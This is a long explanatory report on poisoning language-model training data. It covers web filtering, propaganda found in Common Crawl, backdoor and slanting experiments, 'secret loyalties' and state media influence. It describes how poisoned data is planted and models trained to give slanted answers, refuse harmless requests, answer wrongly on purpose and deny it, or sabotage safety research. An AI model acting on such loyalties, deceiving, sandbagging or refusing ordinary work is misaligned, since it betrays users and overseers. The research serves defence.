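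### What machine rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The paraphrasing removed almost all text that looked odd. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages and word-for-word repetition of a question in 1.0%, but claims that one company's product was better than a rival's survived in 65.3%. Both results are consistent with good paraphrasing, which drops noise and keeps the meaning, including any false or slanted claims.

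When harmful answers were tied to a trigger, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of the surviving text could no longer train a model to connect the two. Rewriting therefore offers good protection against backdoors that depend on a strange string of characters, including the gibberish backdoor behind the 250-document figure. It offers much less protection against an ordinary sentence saying that Talvorin and ibuprofen are safe together, and may even help the attacker by giving the sentence an encyclopedic tone.

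### How much depends on the filters

Graf and colleagues tested one set of filters and caution that others may give different results. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found large differences between filters when they tested articles from Poison Fountain, a service that generates articles and computer code with deliberate mistakes. Website owners who object to AI companies taking their work can redirect crawlers to it. The researchers ran the articles through their own reconstructions of three well-known filtering systems. The DCLM filter kept 0.1% of the articles, the FineWeb filter kept 13.0% and the C4 filter kept 50.8%. If the share of other planted text that passes the filters varied as widely, the 0.13% estimate for comments could be far too high or too low for any particular developer.

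None of the three systems removed the articles for being wrong. Most rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. The same rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

Code got through more easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the largest public code-sharing site. Three of the researchers checked a sample from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code files. The test results assume that someone has uploaded the faulty code to a public site, which at least one tool already does automatically.

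The filters do what developers built them to do, which is to remove spam, menus and garbled text from billions of pages with little computation. Checking whether each page is true would be a different task and take far more work.

### What crawlers have collected from propaganda sites

A simulation cannot show whether real propaganda gets this far. To find out, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations, then tested whether a large language model could recite any of them. It published the audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, in April 2026.

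Its main subject was the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish posts in bulk from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts more than 15 million articles in 47 languages since June 2023. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

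That is a thousandfold increase from a very small base. The English site had published 2.4 million articles by October 2026, so Common Crawl had probably collected only a few per cent of its output. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles had been in a single crawl, they would have made up 0.002% of it. This amount of text is likely to matter mainly in a data void, where little else has been written on the topic.

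DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda articles. It needed a large model that had only been pretrained, because post-training makes it harder to get a model to recite its training data, and developers seldom release such models. It used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B Base, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles.

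The lab therefore tested older material. It gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab thinks this repetition is why the model could recite it.

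A model is very unlikely to produce a long passage of a news article by chance, so the text was almost certainly in its training data. It is less clear how the text got there, since other sites may have copied the article and Meta may have collected it separately. RT published the article openly for human readers, so the case shows that state propaganda reaches training sets, but not that anyone planted it for that purpose.

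DFRLab next tested pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but this time DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them but each page appeared too few times to be memorised. A model can pick up a claim without being able to recite the page it came from, so the recitation test can show that a text was in the training data but not that it was absent.

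The Chinese sites failed because of how their pages load. Google has linked these sites, which spread Chinese state media under other names, to a group of public relations firms it calls Glassbridge. A script loads each article after the page opens, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, just as it saves empty advertising slots. DFRLab checked several and found no article text in any. But the same sites also carried paid press releases as plain text, and the model could reproduce nearly word for word the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's announcement of a documentary about the Iraq War. It could also reproduce phone numbers and addresses from the firms' own announcements. The sites' designers probably never considered crawlers when they decided how each kind of page would load.

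### Why an archived page may never reach a model

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". It has good evidence that a model learned text from RT and the press releases, but for the Pravda network it has shown only that pages reached an archive from which developers select some material.

Getting text into a web archive can be much easier than getting it into a training set, as the case of the nonsense page in FineWeb shows. That page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for the output of such tools at eight web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three of them. It saved nothing from the other five, for ordinary reasons such as a limit on how often visitors could load pages.

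FineWeb includes crawls only up to June 2025, so the researchers used 53 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved earlier that year. They searched two crawls that contained 36 of these pages, along with more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept, and found one of the pages in FineWeb. Its text is meaningless (one phrase is "the Red Sox against the Dutch"), yet FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its time stamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second, so there is little doubt that it reached FineWeb through Common Crawl.

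One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. A single page is too little to establish a rate, but the agreement is some reassurance that such simulations resemble what happens in practice.

Larger counts need more careful interpretation. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found nearly two million matches in 2024 alone, plus almost 29,000 in Nemotron, a filtered training set from the chipmaker NVIDIA. But the count begins in 2013, ten years before the network's first known articles, and two-thirds of the matches are in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and appears in the names of long-established newspapers, which probably account for much of the total. Brandizzi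 estimates that only 2.68% of the matching documents were hardcore propaganda. If the same proportion held in Nemotron, fewer than 800 of its documents would be hardcore propaganda from this search.

There is therefore less direct evidence of propaganda in filtered training sets than one would expect from the largest numbers. There is still more than in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues found no sign of anyone exploiting lapsed domains. People now run poisoning tools openly and announce new versions. Poison Fountain's developer released 11 versions between February and June 2026.

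### Ways in that avoid the crawl

Someone who supplies text directly to a developer avoids most of these losses. In the formula for comments, the first two probabilities become 1, and the third may be close to 1 if the developer trusts the supplier.

People who write and rate examples for post-training have this kind of access, as do people who share free collections of such examples. In experiments, planted examples have changed how models follow instructions and what they learn from human ratings. The person or organisation that maintains a shared collection is another weak point. Carlini and colleagues note that users trust that everyone receives the same data. An attacker who gained control of a maintainer's account could give one company a poisoned copy and everybody else a clean one. Hashes supplied by the maintainer would not help, because the attacker could replace those too.

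An employee who can edit the filtering code would need even less luck, because they could exempt a chosen source from filtering or add text after the last filter has run.

A manipulated model can also pass a planted claim into later training data. Suppose a chatbot has learned that Talvorin and ibuprofen are safe together. Pharmacies use it to write leaflets and post them on their websites, and the next crawl collects them. The claim now comes from real businesses with no connection to the attacker, so blocking the attacker's sites no longer removes it. The claim could also enter more directly if the developer uses a manipulated model to rewrite web pages for training. The model could add the claim to pages that never mentioned it, in the clean prose that quality filters are built to keep.

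## What forms can attacker-controlled writing take?

A false sentence about Talvorin and ibuprofen is one of the simpler outputs an attacker might want. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers showed that a manipulated model could also slant its answers about a person, insert a brand name, refuse ordinary questions or produce nonsense. Those experiments used models far weaker than today's chatbots, so they show which distortions are possible, but not how easy they would be to produce in a current commercial model.

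### One false fact

In *PoisonGPT* (July 2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

Huynh and Hardouin used ROME, a method that changes a finished model's weights so that a chosen subject leads to a new answer, rather than altering the training data. Their result therefore shows how a model with one planted fact looks to its users, but not whether anyone could plant that fact through the web. The altered model scored within 0.1% of the original on the ToxiGen benchmark, and they concluded that such tests could hardly detect the edit. But ToxiGen concerns hateful language about social groups, so it would not have caught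 an answer that named the wrong astronaut. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a product for tracing where models come from. Huynh later called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact", in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Huynh and Hardouin showed only that a model's answer to one question had changed, whereas Slocum and colleagues produced a wider effect on a model's reasoning in 2025.

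### A slant on a chosen subject

Many requests have no single right answer. Summaries of the same news article, for example, can be more or less kind to its subject. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this. A "spinned" model still writes acceptable summaries, but when the article contains a word chosen by the attacker, it tends to write ones that suit the attacker.

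Researchers trained BART, a model with 140 million weights, to summarise BBC news articles with two aims. The first was to produce summaries close to ones that people had written. The second applied only when the word "Bolshevik" appeared in the article, and was to produce summaries that a second model classified as positive. The clean model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time. The manipulated model's were positive 65.3% of the time when the word was present and 40.3% when it was absent. The score for overlap with the human summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so a routine quality check would have shown little wrong.

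That result required control of the training process. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov only added planted examples to somebody else's dataset, the positive share reached 53.7%, with planted examples making up more than a quarter of the enlarged set. They called the wider danger "propaganda-as-a-service": a supplier could build a custom model for any name and any slant, including for a new politician or product that nobody has yet written anything biased about.

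*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect from far less planted text. A virtual prompt is an instruction that the user never typed but that the model acts as if it had received. If someone asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan, the poisoned model answers as though the request had ended with "Describe Joe Biden negatively." To make the planted examples, the researchers sent questions about Biden to an OpenAI model with such an instruction attached, then deleted the instruction and kept the questions and answers.

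Yan and colleagues mixed these examples into the post-training data of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights. Planting 52 examples among 52,000 raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%, and planting 520 raised it only to 44.5%. With 520 examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. They suspect that the pretraining data contained a great deal about abortion and little about OpenAI, which fits the idea that planted text competes with other text on the same subject.

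The researchers call their attack a backdoor, but it is untriggered poisoning, because the cue is the subject itself and the attack reaches every ordinary user who asks about Biden. They also tried it on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

The stage of training probably explains part of this success. Yan and colleagues planted their examples in the last stage, so there was no later clean post-training to weaken the slant, as there was for Graf and colleagues. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-4.1, favourable attitudes to subjects such as Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. In most cases, the training set consisted entirely of planted examples.

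### Promotion and needless refusal

An attacker may want a model to mention something nobody asked about. Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, automated the creation of training examples for this purpose with a method they called AutoPoison. They took ordinary questions, told GPT-3.5-turbo to include the word "McDonald's" in its answers, and paired those answers with the original questions. Each planted answer was fluent and responded to the question, so a person checking it might see nothing wrong.

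The researchers fine-tuned models with up to 6.7 billion weights on 52,000 examples, 1% to 10% of them planted. The models mentioned McDonald's more often as the planted share rose, and the effect was stronger in larger models. When asked to name famous Swedish companies, one model listed McDonald's first. In further tests, an invented brand called Snake Emporium was easier to insert into a model's answers than McDonald's, perhaps because the model had learned nothing else about it.

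Shu and colleagues also taught models to refuse harmless requests, this time by telling GPT-3.5-turbo to explain why it could not answer. A model trained on these responses declined to help with a broken air conditioner, saying it had no access to the machine. A user could easily mistake such a refusal for caution. If a patient asked about Talvorin and ibuprofen, they would miss the warning even though nothing in the response was false.

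To show that poisoned models look normal, the researchers report that the clean and poisoned versions both scored about 25.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is weak evidence because guessing on the test's four-option questions would score 25%, so the model had almost no measurable knowledge to lose.

AutoPoison was less effective at slanting answers on one subject. Yan and colleagues used it to slant answers against Biden, with 1% of the training examples planted, and 10.5% of answers were negative, compared with 44.5% for their own method. Their planted examples were all about Biden, while AutoPoison spread the same instruction over unrelated questions.

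A brand name in an answer can come from paid advertising as well as from an attacker. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, describe how a provider could insert advertisements into answers by adjusting the probability of each token as the model writes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on why accuracy is too narrow a standard for AI answers, reports a user's complaint that ChatGPT promoted a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. A reader cannot tell whether such a product appears because of planted training text, a web page or a paid arrangement. Clear labels would let readers identify paid advertising, but attackers would not label the text they plant.

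### Nonsense and deliberate failure

Researchers often plant gibberish, partly because it is easy to measure. Shu and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which poisoned models produced random tokens or repeated the trigger phrase. An attacker who used the name of a subject as the trigger might make a model useless on that subject, which would amount to censorship. This might take more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, because there is so much ordinary text about real subjects.

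Newer test models fail less obviously. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of tools for detecting deception, uses several models that the UK AI Security Institute trained to misbehave. One answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish. Another invents plausible references when the subject is AI safety. The institute also trained both to deny this when asked.

Other models in the set respond according to who is asking. One assumes, without saying so, that the user is a woman and adjusts its advice to fit. Another gives uncritical praise to anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everybody else. These models show that a distortion can depend on the reader as well as on the subject. They are not evidence of what an outsider could do, because the institute built them on purpose and had full control of their training.

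### Secret loyalties

Unlike the distortions described so far, which fix in advance what the model will write, a secret loyalty may fix only whom the writing should benefit. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company executive or anyone else with enough power to arrange it. A year earlier, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* had raised the same concern in a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power. Forethought considered the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, because they could order their AI systems to make the next generation of systems loyal to them.

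Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from one fixed response to whatever it predicts will be most useful to the principal. The examples below cover the four combinations of narrow and broad. Three come from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026), and the fourth is the Talvorin backdoor.

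| | Fixed behaviour | Behaviour the model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow conditions | The name of a clinic chain makes the model call Talvorin and ibuprofen safe together | During research on AI safety, the model sabotages the work and passes its loyalty to its successor |
| Broad conditions | Whenever a task would benefit the principal, the model does it, even if it would normally refuse | The model looks for openings in every conversation and takes any action that it is unlikely to be caught taking |

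PoisonGPT is close to the Talvorin backdoor on both axes. The slant against Biden is a little further along each, since any question about Biden triggers it and the wording of the answer varies. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first narrow secret loyalties in open models. The models favoured a chosen politician in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate the loyalty, and audits that relied on questioning the models mostly missed it.

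Kwon and colleagues also cite a deployed model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the head of its developer, xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper, reserves the term "secret loyalty" for loyalties that somebody caused intentionally. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4's behaviour resembled a secret loyalty but does not meet that definition.

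Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which ordinary training produces harmful goals that nobody planted. A secret loyalty has a human behind it, and this gives defenders several advantages:

- The list of plausible principals is short, perhaps 25 high-priority names, or up to 2,000 if it includes everyone with inside access. Auditors can test for loyalty to each.
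- An attacker will probably direct an AI research assistant to do the technical work, so a company can watch what its staff ask such assistants to do.
- One attacker is unlikely to reach every AI company, so models from different companies can check each other.
- Once a company catches the attacker, it can remove that person and retrain. Catching one misaligned model leaves the cause in place.
- Defenders who know how an attacker installs a loyalty can install one themselves and study the traces it leaves. Banerjee presents this as a possibility, not a likelihood.

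The argument is only that this problem is easier than misalignment. Banerjee points out that cross-checking fails if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not, and that a government's agents are hard to keep out permanently. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that a broad loyalty has no fixed trigger, so tools that search for one may find nothing.

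Several of these advantages also assume that the attacker works inside a company. Planting text on the web requires no staff conversations that a company could monitor, and the text can enter several companies' training sets at once. Their models might then share a distortion, and their answers would seem to confirm each other. This matters more for false facts and slants than for loyalties, because planting a loyalty is probably harder. In the discussion under the same post, its author suggests that teaching a model to pursue someone's interests as a goal may take far more planted examples than teaching it one fixed action.

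### How a manipulated model differs from a troll farm

A manipulated model can respond to a situation the reader has described, whereas workers at a troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post under false identities, have to guess at their audience. A patient who mentions a sore knee, a long flight and a prescription for Talvorin could get an otherwise sensible travel plan that includes ibuprofen.

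People are also more likely to trust a chatbot's answer than a stranger's post, because they chose the chatbot themselves or their pharmacy or employer chose it for them. The answer is harder for other readers to dispute and for journalists to collect than a public post, because it usually has one reader and the next person to ask gets different wording. The company that runs the model pays for the computing, so the attacker doesn't have to.

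An attacker who plants text in training data gives up some control in return. A troll farm can change its story within hours of a news event and see how people respond, but this attacker must wait for the next model to change the message and may never learn whether it worked. Attackers could also combine the two methods by running a spun model themselves and posting its output on social media, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe. That makes a troll farm cheaper, but its posts still come from strangers.

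### A million questions a day

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a certain subject a million times a day, and planted text slants 3% of the answers. Both figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how a low rate adds up:

1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 slanted answers a day

30,000 × 365 = 10,950,000 slanted answers a year

If slanted answers occur at random, someone who asks ten questions has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of getting at least one. But the slant would probably depend on how a question is worded, so some people would see it repeatedly and others never. These figures also don't measure whether slanted answers persuade anyone.

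### Subtle and blatant distortion

The total effect of a distortion depends on how much each answer does and how long the distortion lasts. An attacker might therefore prefer a weak slant to a shocking falsehood. The next comparison keeps the 30,000 answers a day and adds more invented figures:

| | Blatant distortion | Subtle distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mislead the reader | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
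| Days until discovery and repair | 1 | 365 |
| Misleading answers in total | 3,000 | 10,950 |

Each blatant answer is a hundred times as effective as a subtly distorted one, but after 100 days the subtle distortion has the greater total effect. This result depends entirely on how long the subtle distortion stays hidden, and researchers disagree about how hard it is to find. Yan and colleagues read their model's answers about Biden and found the bias hard to spot without looking things up. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because standard tests reveal it fairly easily.

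A slant that readers miss in a single answer can become visible when a tester compares thousands. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers about Biden, the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, even though people found the individual answers convincing. Smaller slants take more answers to detect. Suppose a clean model is negative about a subject in 10% of its answers and a poisoned one in 13%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 1,800 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably. That is practical for one subject, but the tester has to think of the subject first. Testers might therefore miss a slant against one local politician, while a bias in favour of a whole country would show up in many of their tests.

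Studies of poisoning can also undercount subtle effects. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a study of poisoning through user feedback, another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the planted claims. The study counts answers scoring 0.4 or higher as poisoned. It labels those scoring between 0.25 and 0.4 "subtle influence" and leaves them out of the attack's success rate.

Whether a reader notices a single false fact depends on what they already know. Almost anyone would notice a claim that Gagarin went to the Moon, but only a pharmacist or doctor is likely to notice a wrong answer about Talvorin. Errors of the second kind may be the most dangerous, because one answer can cause serious harm and the people who rely on it are the least able to recognise the mistake.

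## Does state control of the media already shape what models say?

The distortions described so far are deliberate, but a government that controls its country's press may change models without trying to, because the articles it orders and the criticism it suppresses help determine what a crawler finds. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this effect. No single study would be enough, but together they make a good case that the effect is already present in commercial models, mainly when people ask about a government in the language of the country it rules.

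### Government scripts in the training data

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that directs the media, orders both party and commercial newspapers to print state-scripted articles. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 articles that earlier research had linked to such orders with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of these articles "state-coordinated media".

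They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents (1.64%) did. Documents about football or the weather matched at about that rate, but the rate reached 24% for documents about some political leaders and institutions.

Most of the matching documents shared only some passages with the state's articles, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. Official phrases seem to have spread to ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked every known official source would still collect most of this text.

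The researchers also say that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because it counts official wording found anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site, even though other sites often copy it. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still about 12 to one.

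An open training set cannot show what companies used for their own models, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models directly. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave the models the first ten words of each. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced nearly the original ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web.

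The state's slogans were not easy to guess. In a sample of Chinese web text, only about 6% of them had just one ending, compared with 44% of ordinary phrases. The models' training data therefore very probably included the official wording, though the test cannot show whether it affected their answers on politics.

### Testing cause and effect

For that, the researchers had to change a model's training data and see what happened. They used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in a version with 13 billion weights that had seen very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of three copies on different Chinese texts:

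- news articles scripted by the state
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages, with documents resembling state-coordinated media removed

Each copy then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the original model, which had received only the post-training.

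When asked about China in Chinese, the model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of paired comparisons. This does not mean that 80% of its answers praised the government. Some changes were large, however. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy.

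The copies differed only in the Chinese text they were trained on, so that text must have caused the differences between them. The argument relies on this experiment to show causation, because the other five studies are only observations of existing data and models.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the strongest effect. Some of the slant therefore comes from Chinese web text in general. But the government also censors the Chinese web, so the study cannot separate the views people hold from the views they are allowed to express.

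The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The Chinese text was concentrated and came at the end of pretraining, when new material tends to affect a model more. The model read at most 512 tokens of each of the 6,400 articles, or about 3.3 million tokens in total. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they say they do not know how closely their method matches what companies do.

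The slant became smaller when the post-training examples were translated into Chinese. Post-training also weakened many of the planted behaviours in poisoning experiments, and here it seems to have worked better in the language that carried the slant. A company that post-trains its models mainly in English may therefore leave more of these slants in place in other languages.

### The same question in two languages

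The retrained model's slant was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker still in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

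The researchers then tested four models with a different set of questions and used language models to judge the answers. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap between languages.

| Model tested | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Because questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, the fifth study used 822 questions about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half the users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, which other people may then read.

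These comparisons cannot show whether the Chinese answer is too kind or the English one too harsh, because the judges rated how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. The difference could also have other causes. Chinese writers may think well of their government without any pressure from it, and companies may have trained their models more carefully in English.

Direct control of a model has a stronger effect on its answers than state control of the press seems to have. DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

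### A correlation across 37 countries

If control of the press helps cause the slant, the slant should be weaker where the press is free. Waight and colleagues tested this across 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions in the national language and in English, then compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

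The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government and institutions when answering in its own language. For the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in the other language, or less favourable.

This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from freer ones in other ways. Their languages may have less text online, for example, or models may have had less post-training in those languages. Only ten of the 37 countries fell into the index's two least free categories, so a few unusual cases could have a large effect on the correlation.

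Further checks make some of these explanations less likely. When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, which suggests that the models were not just more positive in certain languages. The original pattern held in most tests that used Spanish or Chinese in place of English, and it held with other measures of media freedom. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, probably in part because Claude tends to avoid judging them.

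No set of checks can exclude every other difference between countries. The case for a causal link depends on both this result and the Llama experiment, which showed that state-scripted text can produce such a slant. The evidence does not establish how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media. Measuring that would require training a large model twice, once with the state media text and once without it, which would be extremely expensive.

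### Newer models

The main studies tested models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated the phrase test and the comparisons between languages on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found the same main patterns.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting. They also made the scoring more generous, but did so for old and new models alike.

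The repeated 37-country test leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result covers only about two-thirds of them. Refusals can also protect a government. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

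### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues call what they found "institutional influence". Powerful institutions shape the text that people read, and so also shape the models trained on it. The researchers believe this influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

A government can shift the balance of text by repeating its own message and censoring others. In the simple model of training used earlier, the probability of a statement depends on how often it appears compared with competing statements. Suppose that 60 passages in some language praise a leader and 40 criticise them.

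| | Praise | Criticism | Probability of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| The state doubles the praise | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| The state removes 30 critical passages | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Both | 120 | 10 | 92% |

In this example, censorship has a larger effect than repetition. It is also harder to detect, because a researcher can search a training set for scripted articles, as the first study did, but not for criticism that nobody was allowed to publish.

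Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, words it consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Uyghur, spoken mostly in the Xinjiang region of China, seems to be such a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data it examined, the highest share it reports for any language.

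English has far more text from other sources, but among its pages from state media, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often do not charge readers, which makes their articles easier for crawlers to collect.

None of this is data poisoning in the strict sense, which requires an intention to change a model. Whether it breaches content integrity depends on how openly the state acts. A state news agency that praises the government under its own name does not breach it, any more than an open campaigner does. A commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting deceives its readers, and a model trained on the article passes the deception on. It seems reasonable to call that a breach, even if the officials who wrote the script did not intend to influence a model.

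The lack of intent may not last. Now that the effect is known, a government could order the same articles partly for their influence on models. The text might not change at all, but publishing it would then count as poisoning. (The mass republishing of the Pravda network has already raised this suspicion.)

### Whose views does English carry?

One obvious reply to this research is that text in every language carries the views of powerful institutions. *State media control influences LLMs*, a blog post responding to the research, argues that the test applied to Chinese propaganda applies equally to American national narratives in English. As an example, it contrasts George Washington's treatment of Black soldiers with the version of history the state usually promotes.

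Waight and colleagues accept much of this. They write that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models in the same way, and one of their tests shows American influence. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses. The models most often gave the age in the American schedule, doing so 64.8% to 77.8% of the time. Many countries follow the same schedule, but even where the official advice differed, the models gave the American age in 50.8% to 68.8% of cases. Parents in those countries could therefore get the wrong age for a vaccination even if nobody had censored or scripted anything.

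The reply also shows a weakness in the comparisons between languages. The studies mainly compared other languages with English, so they provide little evidence about any slant in English itself.

The cases still differ in whether people can publicly dispute the official account. A historian who rejects the official story of Washington can publish in English, and the next crawl may collect the criticism alongside the story. Chinese censors remove much of the equivalent criticism before a crawler can find it. Many Chinese newspapers also print the same centrally issued text, so they appear to agree independently, whereas American institutions often contradict each other.

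The 37-country result supports this distinction. If models only absorbed the pride that people everywhere take in their own country, they should also favour free countries in those countries' languages, and they generally did not. But the difference is one of degree, since a free press can also repeat a government's claims with little challenge, especially in wartime.

A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers. Chinese and English speakers would then get much the same answers about China, but Chinese speakers would get whatever slant English text contains instead of the slant of a censored web.

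## Are deployed chatbots repeating planted claims?

Chatbots sometimes repeat claims that propagandists, activists and companies have planted online, though researchers disagree about how often. In audits published since March 2025, chatbots repeated Russian propaganda in 5% to about a third of their answers. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure. Most cases that can be traced to a source involve web search. The audits do not establish that planted text changed any model during training.

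### A network with few readers

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, whose bulk copies of Russian state media have reached Common Crawl. Few people read it. One of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The network's accounts on X had 23 followers on average, while its sites published about 20,000 articles every two days. NewsGuard cites a study by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which concluded that the network was probably writing for machines and called the tactic LLM grooming.

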